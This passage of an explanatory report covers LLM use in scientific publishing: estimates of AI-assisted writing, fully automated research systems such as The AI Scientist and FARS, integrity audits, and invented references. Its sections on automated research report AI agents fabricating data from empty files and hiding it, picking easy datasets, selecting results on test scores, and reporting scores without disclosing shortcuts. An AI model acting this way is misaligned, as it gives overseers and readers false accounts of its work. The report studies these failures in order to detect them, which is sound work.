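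Biomedical papers may have the same problem, but Holzwarth and colleagues also ran a version that avoids it. They took one random 255-word passage from each section to keep the lengths about equal. In December 2025, 68% of the passages from discussion sections showed signs of AI use. Each came from a different paper, so roughly two-thirds of papers or more had assisted text in the discussion alone. It therefore seems safe to say that most papers are affected, though the 89% figure is less certain. Only 40% of passages drawn from anywhere in the main text showed signs of AI use, so much of the text in an affected paper may be the author's own.

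Saad and Ting measure how often the marker words occur in a given length of text. To learn what assisted writing looks like, they used 392 papers whose authors had disclosed using a model. They estimate that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 were AI-assisted, and 87% of those from the first half of 2026. The 2025 estimate ranges from 36% to 80% depending on their assumptions. Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, found signs of LLMs in 57% of 2025 articles from four large publishers. Holzwarth and colleagues note that more than 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley used LLMs to help with writing.

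Another method does not use a projection. Researchers generate text with an LLM, measure its vocabulary, and estimate what mixture of human and AI text would match the literature. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this type of method to study more than 1.1 million papers in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. The result depends on which LLM the researchers use and how they prompt it. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two studies of this type estimated the AI share of computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 35% and 18%.

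All the word-counting methods depend on a guess about how people would write today without LLMs. The estimates are too high if people pick up words that LLMs overuse from their reading, and too low if authors delete words that reveal LLM use. Saad and Ting found that "delve" became less common after mid-2024, once it was notorious. Assisted astronomy papers used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026, even though more authors were using models.

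### More papers, and a weaker signal

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used 2.1 million preprints to examine how researchers' output changes after they start using LLMs. The preprints were posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for the social sciences). To learn a model's typical vocabulary, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They counted an author as an LLM user from the first abstract that resembled these rewrites, and compared the change in that author's output with that of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs.

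Users' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to the comparison group. When Kusumegi and colleagues also divided the authors by background, the gains ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia.

These figures don't prove that LLMs caused the increase. The method can detect LLM use only once an author posts a paper, so it is more likely to flag authors during productive spells. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they examined only abstracts and would miss authors who heavily edited the model's text. But the data end in mid-2024, and today's models can do far more of the work.

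The study also found that polished prose has become a misleading sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract based on the length of its sentences and words. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if they were written without LLMs, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

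Complex, fluent academic prose used to take effort and knowledge of the field, so people who could write it had often done careful work. A model can produce it with almost no effort, whatever the quality of the research, which explains why such prose would stop being a signal of quality. The signal may have reversed because authors with little to say relied most on the model, or because reviewers disliked prose that sounded like ChatGPT. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will now rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which would hurt many of the researchers whom LLMs have helped most.

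### Authors who write in a second language

Most leading journals publish in English, so researchers who aren't native speakers spend extra time on writing or pay for editing. They now use LLMs much more than native speakers do. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers show signs of LLM use, compared with 37% from countries where most are. Their estimates range from 28% for the UK to 85% for South Korea.

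In 2022, 92% of papers from English-speaking countries contained a word from a fixed list of marker words, compared with 79% of papers from other countries. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%, so on this crude measure the difference in vocabulary has almost disappeared. This is a benefit, because a reviewer is now less likely to mark down a sound experiment for awkward English, and its author has more time for research.

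The difference in use may be smaller than it looks. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use LLMs just as often but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. Holzwarth and colleagues sorted papers by the first author's institution, not by native language, so a Korean scientist working in Manchester counts as British.

*Nature*'s respondents overwhelmingly accepted AI for editing, but an AI detector may still flag an author who has used it or paid a human editor. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing and found that some detectors were more likely to label academic texts as AI-generated after editing. Others gave the edited versions lower scores, so two journals with different detectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same author.

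### Why polishing and generation look alike

Word counts do not distinguish a paper whose author wrote every sentence and had a model smooth the English from one in which a model invented the whole study, since both may contain words like "underscores" and "crucial". Andrew Gray of University College London says this makes it hard for journals to pick out low-quality AI-generated work, according to 王's report.

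The counts also cannot establish whether any one author used a model. In the invented example, 400 papers contained a word from the short list, but 100 of them were written without a model, so an editor who accused all 400 would be wrong a quarter of the time. Kobak and colleagues warn that their method cannot identify individual abstracts written with a model, and Saad and Ting chose not to publish their estimates for individual papers.

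More detailed measurements do show some differences. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts with 273,420 edited ones, which three models had produced from about 1,000 human originals. Compared with human text, generated text had a more varied vocabulary and more evenly spread words, while edited text had an only slightly more varied vocabulary and less evenly spread words. These features distinguished edited text fairly well from generated text, but much less well from human text.

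So Gray's point holds for word counts but is too strong as a general rule. But the experiment was simpler than real writing, because each edited text started as a complete human one, whereas a researcher might generate a paragraph, rewrite half of it and have the model tidy the rest. *MixDetect* (2026) describes newer work that tries to locate AI editing word by word.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would measure how much of a paper's wording came from a model, not how much of its science did. It would rate a paper translated by a model as almost entirely AI-written, although all the science is the author's. It would rate another paper as almost entirely human-written if the model wrote only the sentence explaining why the treatment worked.

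Only 0.81% of the 2025 astronomy papers declared any use of a model, about one declaration for every 66 papers that showed signs of use. Nearly all the declarations mention grammar, clarity or language editing. Authors who declare are probably not typical, since those who had a model write whole sections have more reason to keep quiet. The blogger telescoper, an editor at the Open Journal of Astrophysics, writes in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (2026) that he has found that even those who declare understate their use. He worries about people who use LLMs to produce plausible but flawed articles quickly, not about competent scientists who use them to work faster.

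### Thinking by writing

Competent scientists may also miss gaps in their own understanding when a model drafts for them. Suppose one of our three researchers is explaining why their method sorts medical images better than its rivals. Halfway through the paragraph she realises that she doesn't know, goes back to the data, and finds that nearly all the improvement comes from one hospital's scanner. If she had given a model the table of results and asked for a discussion, she would have received a fluent explanation and might never have gone back to the data.

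Holzwarth and colleagues argue that writing is closely tied to thinking, and that authors who only proofread a model's text may miss weak arguments. The evidence is mostly indirect. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use an LLM. Those who relied on it heavily were much more likely to write essays that took no side, and they more often said the essay was not in their own voice. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been the most willing to let it write.

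Some parts of a paper, such as the list of equipment, take little thought to write, and having a model write them gives the author more time for the rest. Translating with a model also preserves most of the thinking, because the author has already worked out the argument in another language. A model probably replaces the most thinking in the discussion section, where authors work out what their results mean. Holzwarth and colleagues found the most signs of LLMs there, but it is unclear from their figures how many of those authors had done the thinking before they used a chatbot.

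## Papers produced from start to finish by AI

In a fully AI-generated paper, an AI system comes up with the idea, runs the experiments and writes the text without human intervention. Most systems of this kind study machine learning, because the experiments run entirely on computers. Two systems with unusually full public records are The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers, and FARS (Fully Automated Research System), which a company called Analemma built.

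### How The AI Scientist works

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist as a pipeline that calls existing LLMs in a set order and passes the output of each step to the next. One version starts from working code that a person has supplied. The other, usually called The AI Scientist v2, writes its code from scratch.

The user names a subfield of machine learning, and a model proposes research directions within it. Each proposal has a title, a hypothesis, an explanation of why the research would be interesting and a plan for testing the hypothesis. The model adds its proposals to an archive and can build later ideas on earlier ones.

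A novelty filter then searches Semantic Scholar, a large database of papers, and discards any idea that too closely resembles published work. In the version that starts from supplied code, the system can search up to ten times per idea and reword its query after each set of results. The filter can fail if the search misses an older paper that describes the same method under another name. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that 38% of automated research systems have some kind of novelty check, and that no developer has reported an independent test of whether the check works.

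v2 runs its experiments with a tree search, which tries many variations of the code and keeps extending the promising ones. Suppose it is testing our three researchers' new way of training a program to sort medical images. The first attempt might crash because the images are the wrong size. The system records the error message, marks the attempt as buggy and may later write a corrected copy. If that copy runs, the system can branch further copies from it, perhaps one that trains faster and one that trains for longer. Each attempt is a node in the tree, stored with its plan, code, results and charts. A model that can read images inspects the charts and can mark a node as buggy just for a missing legend.

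In each round, the system picks several nodes to extend in parallel. It sometimes picks a buggy node to repair it. Otherwise, an LLM chooses the working node that looks best based on its performance, how its training went and the quality of its charts.

The search has four stages. First the system gets a basic version running, then it tunes the settings until training is stable on at least two datasets. Next it runs the main experiments, and finally it removes parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. At the end of each stage an LLM picks the best node, and the next stage starts from it. No experiment may run for more than an hour.

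To write the paper, the system fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and charts. It searches for relevant literature in 20 rounds and writes a justification for each reference it adds. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

The last step is the Automated Reviewer, a separate program that runs on OpenAI's o4-mini model. It reads the finished paper, writes five reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, and then acts as area chair and decides whether to accept the paper. Lu and colleagues tested it on real submissions to ICLR. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often it accepts papers that the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. Random guessing would score about 50%. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of whose decisions the model may have seen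 in training, and 66% on papers from 2025, which it cannot have seen. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same submissions.

Although their averages are equal, the human committees and the Automated Reviewer made opposite mistakes. The human committees agreed on 83% of rejections and 48% of acceptances. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer matched 83% of the conference's acceptances and 48% of its rejections, so it would have accepted about half of the papers that ICLR turned down. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of papers differ, and conferences accept only a limited share of submissions. Still, a reviewer that errs towards acceptance is poorly suited to screening out weak papers.

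Lu and colleagues also found that the Automated Reviewer gave The AI Scientist's papers higher scores when the system used newer models and more computing time. Other evidence makes it plausible that the papers improved, but the scores come from a lenient program that evaluates only the finished text.

### One paper passes at a workshop

With the organisers' consent, Lu and colleagues then submitted three papers by The AI Scientist v2 for human review at an ICLR 2025 workshop, a smaller meeting attached to the main conference. The workshop had 43 papers under review. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones.

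The team picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. They checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code implemented it and ran, and that the formatting was correct, but they did not change the work. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept", and ranked in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as agreed in advance, because the field had not yet set standards for publishing such work.

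The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. Only one of The AI Scientist's three was, even though people had already weeded out the weaker candidates. The topic may also have helped, since the accepted paper reported a negative result and the workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", welcomed them. The team's own reviewers judged that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and that none met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. The system's common faults included naive ideas, code that implemented the main idea incorrectly, inaccurate citations, and figures repeated in the main text and the appendix.

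In 2025, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted a paper by an AI system called Zochi. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, call it the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a top venue. But Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, point out that human experts have to approve Zochi's work at three points before it can continue, so the paper is not fully AI-generated in the strict sense.

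### FARS and its 166 papers

Three hand-picked papers are weak evidence of a system's usual output. Analemma's developers instead left FARS running, streamed the run in public and published every paper it completed, good or bad.

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages in producing a paper: ideation, planning, experiment and writing. Each stage has its own agents, which pass on their work through a shared workspace of proposals, plans, code, logs, results and drafts. The workspace serves as the project's memory and lets outsiders trace how a paper was produced.

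The ideation agents started from nine suggested topics, such as memory in AI agents, but could look beyond them. One agent reads the literature and drafts a proposal, another argues against weak directions, and a third accepts the proposal, returns it for revision or rejects it. If a proposal repeatedly fails this check, the system avoids endless revision by going ahead with the best draft available, even though the third agent has not accepted it.

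Tang and colleagues observe that current models, left alone with a long project, tend to attempt everything in one pass and often declare the work finished after a shallow attempt. The planning stage of FARS therefore turns the proposal into an ordered list of small tasks. FARS has to prepare the software, run the rival methods, run the new one, and decide whether the results support the hypothesis before it does any further analysis. In the experiment stage, one agent takes these tasks one at a time, a second agent reviews its plan for each task, and a conventional program checks that the output is complete. If the results contradict the hypothesis, FARS can write them up as a negative finding.

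In the writing stage, an analysis agent works out which claims the evidence supports and links each one to the experiments behind it. A writing agent drafts the text from this outline, and the system then compares the numbers in the draft with the stored results.

The run lasted 417 hours and produced 166 papers on 67 topics, or one paper every two and a half hours. It used 160 graphics processors and cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. Only a small number of the papers were posted to arXiv, after a person had checked their facts and references and labelled them as AI-generated.

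Tang and colleagues recruited reviewers through an open call. They selected 88 of 583 applicants, and 55 of these submitted reviews. The reviewers scored papers on ICLR's scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 6 is the acceptance threshold. Their instructions were more lenient than a conference's. Reviewers were not to mark a paper down for being short, and they were to count a well-tested hypothesis as a full contribution even if it turned out to be false.

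The 282 reviews covered 140 papers, and their scores averaged 3.17. No reviewer gave an 8 or a 10. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with two or more reviewers. At $1,120 per paper, those 95 papers cost about $53,000 for each one that averaged 6, not counting the reviewers' time.

The papers did best on presentation and worst on contribution. Reviewers found fault with the experiments in 93% of reviews, most often because the system had tested its idea on too few datasets or settings. Tang and colleagues required the reviewers, who had access to the code, logs and raw output, to look for breaches of research integrity. The reviewers flagged such problems in 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). The most serious were made-up results, methods described in the paper but missing from the code, and references to works that do not exist.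 The true share may be higher, since nearly a third of the reviewed papers had only one reviewer, who may have missed something.

Analemma's developers recruited the reviewers, and two of the developers are listed as reviewers. Tang and colleagues say readers should not treat the exercise as independent peer review. If this arrangement influenced the scores, it probably raised them, which makes the low average more believable.

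Tang and colleagues also ran FARS's papers and those of six earlier systems through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer. FARS had the highest average score, 5.00, compared with 4.13 for DeepScientist and 2.40 for The AI Scientist v2. Sample sizes were uneven, with only three papers each from DeepScientist and The AI Scientist v2. Human reviewers gave FARS's papers an average of 3.23 (the mean of each paper's average), so this program, too, gave higher scores than people did.

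### What outside testers found

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the first independent tests of The AI Scientist, which Beel, Kan and Baumgart published in 2025. Coding errors stopped five of the 12 experiments the system proposed. Four of the seven papers it completed contained wrong or made-up numbers. Its novelty filter also classified established techniques as new.

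That is now mainly of historical interest, since the system was an early version running on older models. It matters more whether a reader could have noticed such errors. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) took eight papers recognized as outstanding at ICML 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. They reduced each paper to its hypotheses, experimental design and main findings, and had six systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist, write a paper from each outline. Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing, and eight papers were too short to review. An automated review process previously used by a conference for AI-generated research accepted ten of the remaining 37.

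Gaddipati and colleagues had three human experts review each of those ten papers. In 59% of the evaluations, the expert reported fabricated or unsupported claims. The automated and human overall ratings were only weakly correlated (0.29), although ten papers are too few to measure this well.

One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, runs no experiments. It writes text about a topic, at a cost of 46 cents per paper, so any results in its papers could not have come from work it had done. Yet the human experts scored its papers slightly higher than those of the other systems, and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 33% of their evaluations of them, the lowest rate. The sample is small, and the systems mostly ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is well out of date. The results still suggest that experts can struggle to find fabricated claims in a paper's text, even when they know it is AI-generated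 and are looking for them.

Yang and colleagues studied where such inventions come from. They wrote 33 research tasks that no one could complete honestly. In one, an agent had to analyse readings from industrial sensors, but the data file contained only the column headings. The right response was to stop and explain the problem. They ran each task on seven models and had people grade the 231 results. The graders found clear misconduct in 15.6% of the results and unsound work that didn't amount to misconduct in a further 18.6%.

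None of the models tuned on test data or reported only favourable measurements, two of the best-known forms of misconduct. They did much worse when something they needed was missing. In all three tasks with missing data, all seven models made up data, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest cases of misconduct, one in 33 tasks. In that case, it was given an empty sensor file but reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that were not in the file.

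Yang and colleagues then removed the wording that pressed the agent to finish the task. The models made up data just as often but disclosed it more, so the rate of undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The tasks were designed as traps, so these rates don't apply to ordinary research. But empty files and expired passwords are fairly common in long projects, and a system working overnight has nobody to ask for help.

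### Faults that only the logs reveal

An agent can also mislead without making anything up. Luo and colleagues looked for subtler faults in The AI Scientist v2 and in Agent Laboratory, a system that can work alone or with human feedback. They invented a problem that could not have appeared in any model's training data. In it, a hidden rule determines whether a row of coloured shapes is accepted. For example, the row might need to contain exactly three triangles and have a red fourth shape. The systems had to devise a method for classifying the rows and write a paper about it.

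Luo and colleagues tested how AI systems choose datasets. They prepared 20 datasets of graded difficulty, gave them random names to hide the difficulty, and told each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly when it saw only the names, but leaned heavily towards the easy datasets when it could also see the best previous score on each.

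In a second test, Luo and colleagues checked whether the systems cheated with the test data. Researchers train a method on one part of their data, choose between versions of it on another (the validation data), and keep a third for a final test. Luo and colleagues gave the wrong label to 20% or 30% of the test rows, so a method that did not cheat could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%. Neither system consistently beat these limits, so there was no clear sign of cheating. In several cases a system reported a score above the limit because it had used only part of the data or generated its own, which the resulting papers did not mention.

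The most serious fault was in how the systems choose which experiments to report. Luo and colleagues presented each system with five candidate studies, along with their scores on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the ranking of the test scores. This should have made no difference, because researchers are supposed to choose on the validation data. Agent Laboratory picked the best candidate 78.5% of the time before the change and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate nearly half the time. Both systems use an LLM to rate the candidates, and their developers had included the test scores in its input.

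Suppose an AI system tests five versions of a method on 100 images, and each version would correctly sort 70% of all images. By luck, some will score above 70% on the test and some below. The best of the five will score about 75% on average, so if the system reports only that version, it will report a gain of about five percentage points that is due to chance. Rerunning the reported experiment on the same images would not reveal the error, because the score would be 75% again.

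Luo and colleagues then tested whether an LLM could detect these faults. They gave it 200 cases, half of them with a fault, and rules for recognising each kind. It was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the paper, hardly better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The 81.5% figure is probably optimistic for everyday use, because the team had planted some of the faults and the rules described what to look for. The lower figure is more worrying, since most reviewers work from the paper. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code with any paper from such a system.

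### Newer models

The strongest models of late 2026 report their own work much more honestly. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems tied to 15 scientific papers, for a total of 135 submissions. GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5, failed at least one check on every submission.

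*Beyond fabrication* (2026) breaks down an automated judge's verdicts on papers by AI agents, with the same three models in the lead. Checks that compared the paper with the code failed most often, at 52%. Another 38% of checks failed because the judge could not trace a number to its source. Deliberate selection of results was rare. GPT-6 Astra failed none of the checks on its description of its code, while the six weakest agents failed between 56% and 84%.

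This is fast progress on one of the two problems, but none of the 135 submissions, including GPT-6 Astra's, met the standard of the scientist who set the problem. In 120 of them the agent did not follow the required method or protocol, and in 104 its analysis or explanation was inadequate.

Google researchers also checked whether claims in 60 papers from four systems could be traced to evidence. They report in *Scientist One* that every competing system had at least one failure. They designed the checks alongside their own system, which the paper introduces, so the comparison may favour it, but the result fits the independent tests.

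### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

According to Retraction Watch, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came from an unreleased model and solved or advanced 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in 11.

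The model worked without human guidance, so these papers are also fully AI-generated. Three of the 722 were withdrawn (0.4%), while more than a quarter of FARS's reviewed papers received integrity flags. These figures measure different things, and mathematicians may find more errors as they keep reading. OpenAI's model was also far stronger than the models behind most of the audited systems. But much of the difference comes from the subject, because a mathematical proof contains everything a reader needs to check it.

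A program such as Lean can check the whole proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, because nothing outside the proof affects whether the claim is true. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2a + 2b, which equals 2(a + b). Since a + b is a whole number, the sum is even.

Our three researchers claim that their method sorts medical images better than its rivals. That claim depends on facts that no paper can establish. The images must be real and correctly labelled, and the rival methods must have been tuned as carefully as the new one. The training data must not include any test images, and images from other hospitals must resemble the ones in the study. Rerunning the code might take days and would show only that it produces the reported number.

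The check also changes what an AI system can safely do on its own. A model working on a theorem can try a thousand arguments, have Lean reject 999 and keep the one that passes, because trying more arguments doesn't make a wrong one more likely to pass. But if a system tries many versions of an experiment and keeps the best score, that score becomes more misleading as the number of versions grows. In the earlier example, the best of five equally good methods scored about 75% instead of 70%, and the best of 100 would score about 81%. A system can therefore safely try many versions of an experiment only if it cannot access a final set of test data until it has chosen one.

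About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use the proof checker Lean. People have to read the proofs in the remaining 400 or so papers line by line. A sign error in a calculation is the kind of mistake that a human reader can miss and Lean will reject.

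Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. Suppose someone defines an even number as twice any number, instead of twice any whole number. Then every number is even, including 7, which is twice 3.5. Lean will accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, but the theorem will mean only that the sum of two numbers is a number. In research mathematics, where a definition may run to several pages, an expert has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. This is still far less work than checking the whole proof, since the statement is usually much shorter.

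A correct theorem can also be useless. OpenAI's model was given a list of problems, so what to prove was mostly settled before it started. A system that also chose its own problems, as FARS does, could produce any number of true, computer-checked theorems that no mathematician wants, and an editor would still have to reject them one at a time.

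## References that do not exist

An editor who knows nothing about a paper's subject can still check whether the works it cites exist. Invented references are therefore among the easiest AI errors to count, and researchers have looked for them in millions of papers.

In September 2025 the journal PNAS published a commentary on immune tissue around the ageing brain. Nine months later it retracted the commentary because most of the dozen or so works in the reference list could not be found in public databases. The commentary's authors had apparently started from real papers. They gave Microsoft's Copilot a set of PubMed numbers, which identify papers in that index, asked it to turn them into formatted references, and did not check the result, according to *谁的锅* (李 and 梅, 2026).

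### How a model invents a reference

A reference follows a strict pattern of surnames, title, journal, year, volume and pages. A model working from memory writes it as it writes everything else, one likely token at a time. If someone asks for a paper on sorting medical images, the model may begin with a surname that is common in that field, add a co-author who often appears beside it, and build a title from the field's usual terms. Each part is plausible given the parts before it, but the paper may not exist. The model also can't work out a PubMed number from a paper's title, so it has to guess unless it looks the number up or remembers it.

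The earlier argument about birthdays applies only partly to references. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that references tend to appear more than once in the training text, so the statistics of pretraining alone do not force a model to invent them. But many papers have few citations or none, and the birthday argument largely applies to those. Fine-tuning can also encourage the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, so a user who asks for five references on a narrow topic may get five even if only three relevant papers exist.

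### Invented works and corrupted details

An invented reference may describe a work that never existed or describe a real one incorrectly. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detectors, had flagged them with its software and then had people check them.

Of the 100 references, 66 had nothing in common with any real work. One was an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe", supposedly published in a real engineering journal. Another 27 mixed true and false details. One of these listed nine engineers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but gave the wrong title, volume and page numbers. Four had a working link to an unrelated paper. Two still contained template text, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname", and one attributed a plausible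 but non-existent title to what may have been a real researcher.

A reader can usually find a paper despite a wrong volume number in the reference, but cannot find one that was never written. Cases in between are harder to classify. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue that listed only prominent researchers in the field as authors, none of whom had written the paper.

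Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured how often models get citation details wrong for real papers. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for its BibTeX entry. BibTeX is a format that many scientists use to store references, with a separate field for each detail. All three models could search the web.

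The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. They left out 10.1% of the fields, made up 1.8%, copied 1.0% from another work, and got the rest partly right.

When the listed authors were wrong, the title was also wrong 71% of the time, which suggests that the model had described a different paper. When the title was wrong, the authors were wrong only 33% of the time, because many title errors were small differences in wording or formatting. Of the 1,372 entries with an error, 895 had only one or two wrong fields, and just 14 had three or more fields taken from another work. When a model has a search tool and a real paper to look for, its typical mistake is a missing issue number or a wrong page range.

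### What web search fixes

Web search gives a model real papers to choose from, so it has less need to invent one. In a 2023 study that Rao and Callison-Burch cite, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote literature reviews on 42 topics without search. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. These figures can't be compared directly with the BibTeX test, because in that test the user had already named a real paper.

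Models can get the details of a reference wrong even when they search for it. The three models searched for 97.4% of the entries. They got 92.7% of the fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones, and 65.0% for papers published in 2025 and 2026, most of which were too recent for the models to have learned. Only 41% of the page ranges for these recent papers were correct.

Rao and Callison-Burch think that a model often finds the right paper and then writes its details from memory instead of copying them. This would explain why models do better on famous papers, but they acknowledge that the companies' search tools do not show where a detail came from. Search quality also mattered. On recent papers, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of the fields right, while the other two models got less than 57%. Newer models probably do better.

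A more reliable approach is to take the details from a database. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that fetches a paper's official record, then had each model correct its own entry against that record. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search, use the tool and write the entry in one step, that figure was 4.8%. The tool can't help with papers missing from its databases, which happened in about one lookup in nine. The PNAS authors already had the identifiers, so an ordinary lookup would probably have given them correct references.

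Search can also lead a model to references that somebody else invented. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper under a 2024 conference and that other papers had cited it, so looking up the title would have seemed to confirm it. Ansari traced one of the invented NeurIPS references to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected the reference. Ansari suggests that a model learned the false reference during training, although the NeurIPS authors or a search tool could also have copied it from the preprint.

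### Auditing 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They looked only for titles that do not exist, in these steps:

1. They extracted each paper's references and separated out the titles.
2. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and a similar database, OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
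3. They used an LLM to remove entries that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. They then cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again, which cut it to 1.54%.
4. They looked up the remainder in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a clear match there or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

A reference that failed every step might still be real, such as an obscure book or a work whose title the software garbled. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before LLMs as a baseline. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022 and then rose sharply, and they attribute the increase to invented references.

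If 50 of every 10,000 references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 89 did in August 2025, the estimate would be 39 invented references per 10,000, or 0.39%. The calculation wouldn't show which 39 of the 89 were invented. Like the counts of excess words, this method can estimate a total but can't show whether a particular author is responsible.

Zhao and colleagues' estimates for August 2025 differ widely between the four collections:

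| Collection | Papers examined | References examined | Invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, well over half of them in PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed journal articles.

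The arXiv papers have about 30 references each. At a rate of 0.39%, 100 papers would contain about 12 invented references. These would appear in fewer than 12 papers, since some papers contain several.

Zhao and colleagues found that the invented references were spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few worthless ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with some unmatched references, but no more than a tenth, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, the share with at least half unmatched rose by 2.0 points, so such papers are a bigger part of the problem there.

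The baseline method could overestimate the number of nonexistent references if authors' citation habits have changed in other ways, such as citing more new or web-only works that the databases have not yet indexed. This is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because papers with stronger signs of LLM writing have more unmatched references. Other errors lower the estimate. The method counts a reference as real if it has a real title with false authors, or an invented title that several papers have copied from one another. Zhao and colleagues think the true number is probably higher than their estimate.

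The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University who led a separate audit, attributes the delay to publishing times, saying that biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication (interview in 林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*). But preprints have no such delay, and their rise began at a similar time. Zhao and colleagues suggest the cause may be the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which collect references automatically. If so, search may have made each AI-supplied reference more reliable while encouraging authors to accept far more of them.

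### Who cites them and who gets the credit

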